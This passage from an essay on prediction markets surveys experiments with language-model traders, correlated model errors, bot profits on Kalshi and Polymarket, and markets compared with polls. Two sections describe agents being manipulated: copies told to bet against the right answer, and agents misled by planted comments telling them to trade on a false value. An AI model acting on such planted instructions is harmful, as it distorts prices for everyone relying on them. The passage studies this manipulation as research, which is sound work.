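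Newer models have been released since April 2026. Qian's *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports the closest later experiment, which tested Claude Opus 4.8 on similar toy questions but did not use an LMSR. In one test, two signals were worthless separately but together settled a yes/no question, like the two fair coins. A single copy of the model that received both signals worked out how to combine them, and its probabilities captured 90% of the available information. The model could therefore combine the signals well once it had them, whereas Galanis's agents had to infer the missing signals from a price.

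Qian also ran a betting pool, in which all stakes go into one pot and those who bet on the right outcome split it in proportion to their bets. Three agents observed the same fact through sensors that were right 100%, 90% and 75% of the time. In all five runs, the agent with the perfect sensor had at least 99.9% of the money after 40 rounds.

Two copies with identical information should have ended up equally rich, but in two of the four usable runs one finished well ahead. The agents tended to bet everything on one outcome, so a single unlucky difference between the copies could ruin one of them for good. Qian asked every agent to bet in each round, so the experiment leaves open whether the agents with poor sensors would have stayed out if they had had the choice. The pool shows how quickly a market without a subsidy can run out of opponents to bet against. Once the best-informed agent has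 all the money, the others have nothing left to bet, and it can no longer earn anything from its information.

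## Other markets of language models, and errors the traders share

Galanis gave each of his agents a different piece of the answer. Most other market experiments with language models run a simpler test of whether traders will pay a sensible price for an asset whose value they can all calculate. Human traders often fail this test and produce bubbles, in which the price climbs far above the asset's value and then crashes.

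### Markets in an asset of known value

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a classic version of the test in *LLM Trading*. Twenty traders each start with four shares and 100 units of cash and trade for 30 periods. In each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14 units. The average dividend, 0.7, is 5% of 14, so a share is worth 14 units throughout.

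The team ran three markets for each of six models, all from 2024 or earlier, with every trader a copy of the same model. It also ran 19 markets with people. The average price in the human markets was typically about 21 units away from 14, while prices among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o were typically less than one unit away. Among the weaker models, copies of Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, GPT-3.5's price kept rising, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's price fell well below 14 before it recovered. Even the worst of these were typically only about 5 units away. When the six models traded together, the price stayed near 14 in two markets and rose into a bubble in the third.

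Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found a wider range of behaviour among 15 models. Their six traders forecast the price instead of placing orders, and the forecasts set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is what the asset is worth. But if everyone keeps forecasting 100, the price stays at about 98. Each trader is then nearly right and earns 93% of the maximum reward, so nobody has much reason to point out that the asset is worth 60.

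Groups of people produced bubbles in five of six markets. Four of the models produced one every time, Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs, and the other ten never did. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini came very close. Saxena and colleagues think that bubbles need a model of middling ability, able to project an accelerating trend but not to work out the value from the dividends. Qwen3-14B fits this, since it produced bubbles with its reasoning switched on and none with it off. But OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, produced a bubble every time, so ability can't be the whole explanation.

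Mixing models made the outcome hard to predict. One market combined six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. A bubble formed in about half of its 50 runs.

The team also put one stronger model in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini started by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash earned 536 points per period against 388 for the Qwen copies, and it explained its forecasts partly by predicting what the others would forecast. It also made the price swing more. GPT-5 Mini earned only 320, against 406 for the Qwen copies in its market. A stronger model therefore gains from weaker ones only if it anticipates them well. These points were rewards for accurate forecasting, so Gemini 3 Flash did not win them from the others as it would in an event contract.

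*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) finds that the market price depends on what the agents' owners tell them to do. Agents traded a share worth $28 through an order book, starting from a price of twice or half that. Each agent's prompt gave it a style, such as value investor, momentum trader, optimist or market maker, and the agents kept to their styles even when this lost them money. Some mixes of styles brought the price to the share's value, and others produced bubbles. In an information market, such instructions would work like different priors, so they could lead agents to trade without any private information.

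Good pricing in these markets doesn't carry over to every kind of market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated a classic double auction experiment, in which each trader has a private value or cost, and found that prices settled at the competitive level less reliably when the traders were language models than when they were people.

It carries over even less well to pooling information. A trader could price Henning's asset perfectly by calculating its value of 14 and ignoring everyone else, but in an information market, ignoring everyone else keeps the price from reflecting what the traders collectively know. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that in experiments at the Federal Reserve, language-model agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This protects a market from bubbles, but it may also be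 why prices in Galanis's hardest markets stopped near 50p.

### Predictions about betting pools

Qian's betting pools of Claude Opus 4.8 agents involved private signals. Before running the experiments, Qian published his predictions and which results would count as a failure.

The main prediction was that one agent's wealth grows faster than another's by exactly the difference in how much they know. Suppose Ann and Ben bet in the same pool every round, each dividing all their money between "Yes" and "No" according to their own probabilities. Ann's reports are right 80% of the time and Ben's 70%. In the units used earlier, her report is worth 0.193 and his 0.082. Both get the same odds, so the odds don't affect the ratio of her wealth to his. The logarithm of that ratio should grow by about 0.11 per round. After 40 rounds, Ann would typically have about 80 times as much money as Ben.

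| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Differences in growth match differences in information to within 0.05 | Held; the largest mismatch was 0.046 |
| When signals are independent given the outcome, each extra signal adds less to a larger group | Held, within the margin allowed |
| Two signals that are worthless separately are valuable together | Held |
| No group's wealth grows faster than the uncertainty about the outcome allows | Held |
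| Agents with better information end up richer | Held in four of five runs |
| Copies with identical information end up equally rich | Failed |
| A group's behaviour shifts smoothly as incentives change | Qian could not test it |

The first result shows only that Opus 4.8 turned its clues into nearly correct probabilities. Qian calculated both the information and the growth from the probabilities the agents stated, and the two must match if those probabilities are exactly correct. Only the predictions about who ends up richer came from agents placing bets over many rounds.

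As a pool moves money to the best-informed agent, the odds approach that agent's beliefs and reflect less of what the other agents know. This does no harm if one agent knows everything, as in Qian's test, but it would if each agent had read a different report.

The last prediction came from a separate experiment, in which 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One payment drew them towards one position, and a second payment drew them towards another. The theory assumed that the agents would stay spread out and shift gradually as the payments changed. In all 72 runs they bunched together instead, usually around whichever position paid more. When the two payments were about equal, where they bunched was random. The agents also earned a bonus for choosing the same position as their neighbours, so they did not behave alike only because they shared a model.

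### Ten copies and 1.4 forecasters

If copies of a model behave alike, they may also make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens and how it affects a market.

Their main experiment used ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trading through an LMSR with b = 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Every agent started with $100 and carried its winnings and losses across 50 questions, each with three rounds of trading. On its turn, an agent saw the prices, picked an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence exceeded the answer's price, a program bet a share of the agent's money equal to the difference.

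The errors of any two copies had a correlation, ρ, of 0.70. A single copy was wrong on about 30% of questions. If errors were independent, a second copy would be wrong on about 30% of the questions the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.70, it is wrong on about 79% of them.

The effective number of forecasters expresses this as the size of an equally good group with independent errors. Averaging N independent errors divides their variance by N. If each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times that of a single error, so the group is worth

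N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten copies this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4. Adding copies barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here. The experiment agreed. With 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, the market chose the right answer 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, which is no better than one copy answering alone.

Correlated errors cause a second problem if traders mistake agreement for independent evidence. If Ann and Ben are copies of one model that have read the same report, and Ben treats her trade as new information, he counts the report twice and pushes the price too far. The formula doesn't capture this mistake, and Begin and colleagues note that they did not derive the formula from the way an LMSR sets prices.

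### What changes the correlation

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the one raters preferred in each pair. They compared versions of the same model before and after this training.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
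| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The correlation rose every time, but so did accuracy, so the table doesn't show that preference training makes a market worse. Random guessing can account for part of a low correlation, because guesses produce uncorrelated errors. The Princeton model was right barely more than half the time before preference training.

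The results for temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, show the same thing. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.5 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.21, which made ten copies equivalent to 3.4 independent forecasters instead of 1.2. But accuracy fell from 71.2% to 61.9%.

Mixing models is a better remedy. Across four families of small models, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, and adding more agents cannot raise that number above 2.5. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference well within the margin of error.

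These numbers are limited evidence about information markets, because the agents had no private information and the market could combine only their opinions. Fifty agents that each read a different document would tend to misread in the same ways, since they run on the same model, but they would not share the errors in the documents. Questions about misconceptions probably also raise the correlation, because models learn the same false beliefs from similar text.

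The betting rule also kept agents from trading as well as they could. An agent with $100 that is 95% confident in an answer priced at 50 cents bets $45, which moves the price to 68 cents. To maximize its expected profit, it would bet all $100 and move the price to 82 cents.

### Traders told to bet against the truth

Begin and colleagues also replaced some of the ten traders with adversaries, copies of the same model told to identify the right answer and bet against it. The market was right 67.6% of the time with one adversary and 59.6% of the time with nine. It may have stayed this accurate with only one honest trader partly because money carried over between questions, so adversaries that backed wrong answers had less to bet later.

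In a second version, a program cancelled an adversary's bet whenever the price of the right answer was above 65 cents. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight adversaries, and from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine. Begin and colleagues conclude that an LMSR deters manipulators, because overturning a confident price costs too much.

The experiment doesn't support this conclusion. The adversaries stayed out because the program kept them out, using the right answer to do so, and not because they chose to. This filter probably also explains why a market with eight adversaries did better than one with a single adversary. An adversary that shares the honest traders' misconception will bet against it, and so buy the right answer by accident. The program allowed these helpful mistakes, because the right answer was cheap at the time, and blocked many of the harmful bets. Real manipulators face no such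 filter, and Hanson and Oprea's theory of manipulation depends on other traders who can tell that the price is wrong.

### Shared errors in newer models

Several studies have measured correlated errors in larger models, mostly without a market. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

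This measure overstates the problem, because it counts bad luck as a shared error. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and two forecasters both say 50%. Whatever happens, both are off by 50 points in the same direction, so their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither made a mistake. Some of the models' shared error was probably avoidable, since Metaculus users forecast the same questions much more accurately. But those users could follow the news, while the models saw only the question and its background. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude and two Qwen models on Polymarket questions, and the same caution applies to its results. The correlation of the models' squared errors was 0.42 on questions settled before 2025 and 0.62 on those settled after mid-2025, whose outcomes the models were less likely to have seen in training.

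Questions with definite answers avoid this difficulty. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between models was 0.46 on a mixture of tests and 0.38 on a harder one, which made the 15 models equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent ones. Models from the same company were only slightly more alike than models from different companies, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.46 on the mixture. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly gives a figure of 2.2 for a panel of nine models.

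Even these figures can be too optimistic about the hardest questions. Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model failed on the same 17, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. On such questions, no trader in a market of these models could correct the price.

Mixing models also helps less if it means using less accurate ones. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept the same false claim as

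p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

One study read the judgements of 15 open models from their internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, pairing models from different families instead of the same one cuts the chance of a shared mistake from 9.8% to 8.2%. Raising the accuracy of two models from the same family from 80% to about 83% would reduce it by as much. In the study's data, however, choosing models from different families made no consistent difference to shared mistakes.

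A less accurate model can improve a combined forecast if its forecasts differ from those of the other models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that leaving out either one lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Grok 4, the third most accurate model on its own, lowered it by about 1.7.

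All those models worked from the same research notes, and a shared source can mislead every model at once. In Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, agents built on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, searched for their own evidence. On about a quarter of the questions, they still did worse on average than always forecasting 50%. Some of that is bad luck, but a recurring cause was agents following a public consensus that turned out to be wrong.

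Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, compared how seven models traded in 64 invented situations, setting aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between price and value. More capable models behaved more alike, whether or not the same company had made them. They also simulated a market in which agents could see the asset's value. Replacing random traders with language models brought the price closer to that value. But when every agent also read eight comments saying that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, and telling it to trade on a lower figure, the pricing error grew to five to seven times its usual size. The price was then less accurate than with random traders alone.

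Ross's market had no trader with another source of information. In an LMSR, such a trader would have a strong reason to correct the price. If copies of one model have pushed the right answer down to 10 cents, a trader who knows the answer can make up to $230 with b = 100 by buying it back up. A trader who is only fairly sure has to decide how much weight to give the low price. She should probably defer to it if it reflects nine independent opinions, but nine copies of one model provide little more evidence than one opinion, and on an open exchange she can't tell which of the two the price reflects.

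## What live markets with automated traders show

In most of the markets described so far, an experimenter or sponsor supplied the money that traders could win. Kalshi and Polymarket run order books without a large subsidy, so one trader's profit comes from other traders. The exchanges' records show who loses money to whom and how automated traders make their profits.

### What people bet on

The two exchanges' combined monthly volume grew from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July 2026, according to the Pew Research Center analysis *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026). Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). The venture firm a16z crypto put October's total for all prediction markets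 at $123.6 billion, as reported in an AI-written news item, *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (Basis Desk, 2026).

These totals greatly overstate the money at stake because Pew counts each contract at its $1 payout, whatever the buyer paid for it, as PureSource News explains in its summary of an earlier Pew analysis. The difference is largest for parlays, single bets that pay only if several results all happen, which made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's third-quarter volume. On one Saturday in September, Kalshi reported a record $3.01 billion in volume, 38% of it from long-shot parlays (Tupikova, 2026, *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*). Buyers staked only $4.1 million on those parlays, or about a third of a cent for each dollar of reported volume.

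Trading totals based on the prices people paid are much lower. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) gives $28.4 billion for Polymarket and $24.4 billion for Kalshi over the 27 months to March 2026. *Prediction Markets Monitor* (2026), from the gambling research firm EKG, puts American sports trading at $6.0 billion in July 2026, using a measure comparable to bookmakers' stakes.

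Most of this money has little to do with useful information. Schwarz estimated in Asterisk that sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together make up more than 80% of Polymarket's. Trading in the markets whose prices he thought might help someone make a decision peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 US election and had fallen to about $466 million by early 2026, while the median such market shrank from $81,000 to $42,000. So gamblers' money has not spread to the questions a sponsor would care about.

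Even elections are now a small part of trading on Kalshi and Polymarket. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that trading on the US midterms came to $2.7 billion across the two exchanges. Kalshi reported more trading than that on one Saturday in September.

### Who pays the informed traders

Polymarket records each trade on a public blockchain, along with the address of the account, or wallet, that made it. Kalshi's public trade data has no user identifiers, so most of what researchers know about winners and losers comes from Polymarket.

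Roberto Gomez-Cram and three colleagues studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and about $13.8 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. They classed only 3.14% of accounts as skilled, and 67% of accounts bore all the losses, Digital Today reports. Skilled traders and market makers, who were another 0.1% of accounts, took over 30% of the gains, according to LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*

Much of the rest went to lucky traders. Stephanie reports in *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds* that only 12% of the top earners counted as skilled, and that 60% of the lucky winners later lost money. In later data, 44% of the skilled accounts still counted as skilled, far more than chance would produce if 3% of accounts qualify. Bossaerts and colleagues also found only a few informed traders in their field markets. Those markets used the LMSR, so a market maker could cover part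 of the winnings, whereas on Polymarket the losing accounts cover them.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) has data on individual Kalshi traders in election markets. For each group of traders, it compares the chance of winning implied by their prices with how often they won.

| Group of traders | Chance of winning implied by the price | Share of positions that won |
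|---|---|---|
| Made one trade | 43.8% | 27.5% |
| Made over 100 trades, on both sides | 51.4% | 50.7% |
| Made over 100 trades, on one side | 51.0% | 59.6% |

People who traded once overpaid badly, but those who made two to ten trades won more often than their prices implied. Active traders who took both sides, as a dealer does, paid roughly fair prices and supplied about four-fifths of active traders' volume. Active traders who stuck to one side resemble the theory's informed traders. Only 41.7% of all traders finished in profit. Election results tend to be correlated, so a few surprises could account for some of these gaps.

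### Posting a price and accepting one

In an order book, a "maker" posts an offer and waits, and a "taker" accepts an offer that is already there. Suppose the drug contract is worth 63 cents, and makers offer to buy at 62 and sell at 64. A taker who buys at 64 or sells at 62 loses a cent on average, and the maker gains it without knowing anything about the drug beyond the contract's fair price.

In real markets, takers, who accept offers, lose money to makers, who post them. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that successful traders were mostly makers and unsuccessful ones mostly takers. The top 1% of the accounts that made money took 76.5% of the profits. Jonathan Becker found the same pattern in 72 million Kalshi trades, where takers did about 1.1% worse than their prices implied and makers about 1.1% better. Takers lost the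 largest share of their money on long shots, which are cheap contracts on unlikely outcomes.

Part of a maker's profit is payment for letting takers trade at once instead of waiting. Another part compensates for the risk of trading with someone better informed, like Ann. Makers' profits from gamblers who accept their prices cover their losses to informed traders, so makers can offer prices that those traders can profit from.

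New York City Council investigators found that individual accounts had net losses far out of proportion to those of institutional accounts, according to *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026).

### How bots make money

A small share of accounts does most of the trading on Polymarket. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that the most active 1% of makers accounted for 84.1% of maker volume, and the most active 1% of takers accounted for 69.7% of taker volume. Many of these accounts are probably automated.

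Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor at the University of San Diego, counts a wallet as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it trades or makes at least 1,000 trades in all. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, a Bloomberg article by Silverman, Popper and Patino, applied his rule to every Polymarket wallet active since the beginning of 2025. The typical bot made 89 trades on each active day, against 2.2 for everyone else. Although most bots lost money, bots as a group gained $131 million, mostly through 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000. Everyone else lost the same amount in total.

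The rule is crude because it counts a very busy person as a bot and misses a program that trades twice a day. One owner can also have several wallets and hold opposite sides of a contract in different ones.

Della Vedova's study of 222 million trades, summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, found that ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while bots picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. The difference came from the prices they paid. A trader who buys at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time makes an average of 5 cents per contract, but one who buys at 85 cents has to be right more than 85% of the time to profit. Bots entered more than eight days before a contract settled, compared with about three days for casual traders. This earlier entry accounted for roughly 70% of the bots' advantage, and the rest came from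 getting better prices when they traded.

Della Vedova concludes that bots profit from execution, meaning when and at what price they trade, and not from forecasting. The share of winning bets is weak evidence for this, because a trader who pays 20 cents for contracts with a 30% chance of paying $1 loses 70% of her bets but earns an average return of 50%. His finding that no group of traders was more accurate than prices implied is stronger evidence. But someone who regularly buys before the price rises may know something the price does not yet reflect. The study shows that bots can make money without unusual accuracy, but it does not settle whether their trading adds information to the price.

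Automated traders clearly make some of their profit from arbitrage, which means buying and selling related contracts whose prices are inconsistent. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and the "Yes" contracts cost 40, 35 and 22 cents. A bot that buys all three pays 97 cents and is certain to receive a dollar. Arbitrageurs made $40 million on Polymarket in a year, and the largest accounts among them appeared to be bots, according to DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to ‘bot-like’ bettors*. This kind of trading makes the three prices consistent but adds no information about the candidates.

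Some profits may also come from insider trading. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir found more than 210,000 suspicious bets on Polymarket between February 2024 and February 2026, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. The bets won nearly 70% of the time and made an estimated $143 million. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and think insider trading is unlikely to explain their gains. Both can be right if insiders place a few large bets and then stop, while the biggest winners trade constantly. Insiders bring new information to the price, and gamblers' losses reward them for it, as the subsidy does in a sponsored market.

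### Traders that use a language model

Trading records show how often a wallet trades but not what kind of program runs it, so they cannot show how much of the volume comes from AI agents that use a language model. Information about these agents comes from trials and from their owners.

The trials are small. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), ten models traded on Kalshi and Polymarket, partly with real money. In one four-week run, Gemini 3 Pro made 155 trades and lost 1.8%. Luck alone could explain differences of 5% either way in four weeks, so we can learn little about the models from the ranking. Gu and colleagues' live trial on Kalshi was about as short.

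*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed the order books of four Kalshi events from January 2026, so no real money was at risk. An agent using GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, lost 2.8% of its money. A simple program that bought when a price fell well below its recent average, and sold when it rose well above, gained 1.7%, nearly all of it on one Bitcoin event. A program that traded at random lost 0.1%. It did better than the agent mainly because it traded less, 83 contracts against 2,077. Under the fees given to the agent, accepting an offer at 50 cents costs 1.75 cents, so a buyer's probability estimate has to exceed the price by nearly two percentage points before the trade is worth making. Newer models would probably do better, but they would face the same kind of cost.

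Agents have done well against casual traders. In January 2024, Schwarz's company put agents based on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 into a play-money market, and he reports that they outperformed most of the human traders. The owner of a more recent agent on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, credits its success to betting on obscure questions, reacting quickly to news, exploiting small inconsistencies between prices and being well calibrated. The agent uses about $10 of computing a week, which its winnings roughly cover if 100 units of play money are valued at a dollar. Automated traders may therefore only break even on small markets, even though they need no wages.

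Brokers are now bringing agents to real-money markets. After Robinhood's announcement in May 2026, the investing app Public let its customers use agents to trade Kalshi contracts (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). A customer tells the agent what to do, such as buying a contract when the odds of an interest-rate cut pass a certain level. The agent turns the request into fixed rules, the customer approves them, and ordinary code carries them out. The language model writes the strategy but makes no judgement at the moment of trading, including about why someone is offering to take the other side. Many of the "AI agents" that enter prediction markets through brokers may be programmed traders of this kind.

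### Faster prices and less research

Automated traders have dominated stock markets for much longer. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld (2011) studied how algorithmic trading affects prices, using the New York Stock Exchange's move to automatic price quotes in 2003, which reached different stocks at different times. The change increased algorithmic trading, and for large stocks the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Quotes also came to reflect more information before anyone traded on it.

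Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) studied high-frequency traders, who use programs to trade within fractions of a second. These traders tended to buy before lasting price rises and to trade against temporary errors, which makes prices more accurate. But their information predicted prices only a few seconds ahead. Trading this fast updates prices with news that will soon reach everyone anyway.

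Brian Weller (2018) asked whether algorithmic trading also affects how much investors find out. He compared how far share prices moved in the weeks before a company reported its earnings with how far they moved once the report was out. If investors have done their research, much of the movement comes before the report. Across nearly 55,000 combinations of a stock and a quarter, less of the movement came early when there was more algorithmic trading. By his measure, the information in prices fell by 9% to 13% for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading.

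The likely reason is the conflict that Grossman and Stiglitz described. Suppose Ann pays $5 for her report and learns from it that a contract selling at 50 cents is worth 80. If fast programs notice her first ten purchases and buy up the remaining offers, she expects to earn only $3, so the report was not worth buying. The price reaches 80 cents sooner when she buys the report, but next time she may not buy it.

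The same could happen with AI agents. An agent that watches the order book and follows whoever seems informed is cheaper to run than one that reads a thousand pages of trial documents. If most agents follow, the few that read earn less. Stocks differ somewhat because people with an interest in a company's future own its shares anyway, and they lose less than a gambler does when a faster trader trades first. An event contract on an obscure question has few such owners, so it may depend even more on traders who can profit from research.

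### Prices that stay wrong

Fast correction also needs someone who can tell that a price is wrong. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on Manifold in the experiment with 817 markets described earlier. They traded in random directions, so their orders contained no information about the events, and then recorded prices every hour. If other traders had recognised the trades as noise, they would have bought or sold until each price returned to where it started.

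The effect faded over the 60 days but did not disappear. Markets were harder to shift when they had more traders and more trading, or when people could find a probability estimate for the question elsewhere.

This can happen even when traders aren't lazy. Someone who sees a price jump from 50 to 60 cents doesn't know whether the buyer had seen a report. The jump might be informative, so it is reasonable to move one's own estimate part of the way towards the new price. As a result, part of a random error can stay in the price even when everyone trades reasonably. The caution that makes Ben refuse Ann's offer also makes him slow to correct a stranger's mistake. An outside estimate helps by giving traders a reason to disagree with the price.

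Manifold's play money and thin markets make manipulation easier in this test than it would be on a busy Kalshi market, where correcting a price earns real dollars and more people would try. But the small subsidised markets that Buterin proposed for AI agents would also be thin, and agents that give too much weight to the price could leave errors uncorrected for just as long.

### Markets without human losers

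Nearly all of this evidence comes from exchanges where people lose money to programs, professionals and insiders. It shows that these exchanges depend on those losses, but it can't show what would happen if the people losing money left. In Bloomberg's count, the bots gained $131 million, exactly what the other accounts lost. If only the bots had traded, their gains and losses would have added up to zero before fees. The 823 large winners could then have won only from other bots, and owners eventually switch off losing bots.

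It is harder to say whether the prices would get worse. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* points out that a small market without noise traders might be more accurate, because nobody distorts the price, or less accurate, because nobody pays for informed trading. Schwarz's data doesn't clearly support either view. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but he found no significant relationship among shorter ones.

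Hedgers could in principle replace gamblers. Institutional trading on Kalshi grew by 4,124% in six months, and brokers have begun to arrange real hedges, according to Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*. But an economist quoted in the article thinks parlays explain most of the growth, which would mean it still depends on gamblers.

Olas Predict, the network of agents on Gnosis Chain, comes closest to a live market in which agents trade with each other. Olas counted 10 million transactions between agents in its wider system, but these can include payments from one agent to another for a probability estimate, so the total does not measure betting. It also does not measure the money at stake or the accuracy of the prices. Operators also earn staking rewards, so even a large volume on such a network would not show that capable agents trade without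 a subsidy.

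## Markets compared with polling the same agents

Someone who owns fifty agents can poll them instead of using a market. She asks each agent for a probability, combines the answers, and later checks them against the outcome, paying only for the computing. A market makes sense for her only if its price is more accurate than the combined forecast, or if trading does something else that polling can't.

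### How a poll combines forecasts

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how to run such a poll well. Each forecaster states a probability and receives a Brier score once the outcome is known. The score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, summed over the possible outcomes, and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens, and one who said 50% scores 0.5. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best score on average by answering honestly.

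An algorithm then averages the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. In the polls that Atanasov and colleagues ran, the most accurate forecaster counted 13 to 16 times as much as the median one. Finally, the algorithm pushes the average p away from 50%, using

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is greater than 1. The push corrects for the fact that each forecaster has seen only part of the evidence.

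Suppose Ann and Ben have each read a different favourable report, and both say 80%. Cara has read nothing and says 50%. The plain average is 70%. Cara has a poor record, so she gets half the weight of the others, which raises the average to 74%. With a = 2, the formula turns 74% into 89%, close to the 94% that the two reports together justify.

The right value of a depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If Ann and Ben had read the same report, pushing their average away from 50% would make it too extreme. Atanasov and colleagues estimated a from earlier questions and used values between 1.3 and 1.5. For AI agents the best value could even be below 1, which pulls the average back towards 50%. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which leading models were overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions. Copies of one model also add little new evidence.

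Averaging fails when pieces of evidence matter only in combination. In Galanis's Hard markets, each of the three agents knows that a different country met its sales target and honestly answers 25%. The average is therefore 25%, although together they know that the contract will pay. The formula with a = 1.5 makes the error larger by turning 25% into 16%. Even the strongest teams reached the right price by trading only about half the time. An easier remedy is for the owner to ask the agents for their evidence instead of their probabilities and give all three sales figures to one agent.

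### People in markets and in polls

The best head-to-head comparison used human forecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Each year it named the top 2% superforecasters. In the final season, some forecasters traded play money in an LMSR with b = 250, and others answered polls in teams. The table gives their average Brier scores on the same 136 questions. Lower scores are better.

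| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The polls did slightly better in both columns, but chance could explain the difference. Choosing better forecasters improved the score by 0.045, three times as much as choosing the poll over the market did. Even a plain average of the superforecasters' answers scored 0.166, much better than the full algorithm applied to three times as many ordinary people.

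The comparison isn't entirely clean, because poll members could share information with their teams while traders worked alone, and many superforecasters chose which system to join. The formula also helped the poll by pushing its forecasts away from 50%. The superforecasters' market prices had been too close to 50%, as averages are. When Atanasov and colleagues applied the same adjustment to those prices, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, which nearly closed the gap.

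The type of market matters more. In the previous season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned people to an LMSR or an order book and compared the two markets on 147 questions. The LMSR was more accurate, scoring 0.211 to the order book's 0.245, and the order book seemed to do worst where few people traded. An earlier study from the same project found polls clearly more accurate than markets, but those markets used order books. So polls are more accurate than badly designed markets but only about as accurate as well-designed ones.

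### A market, a debate and a single agent

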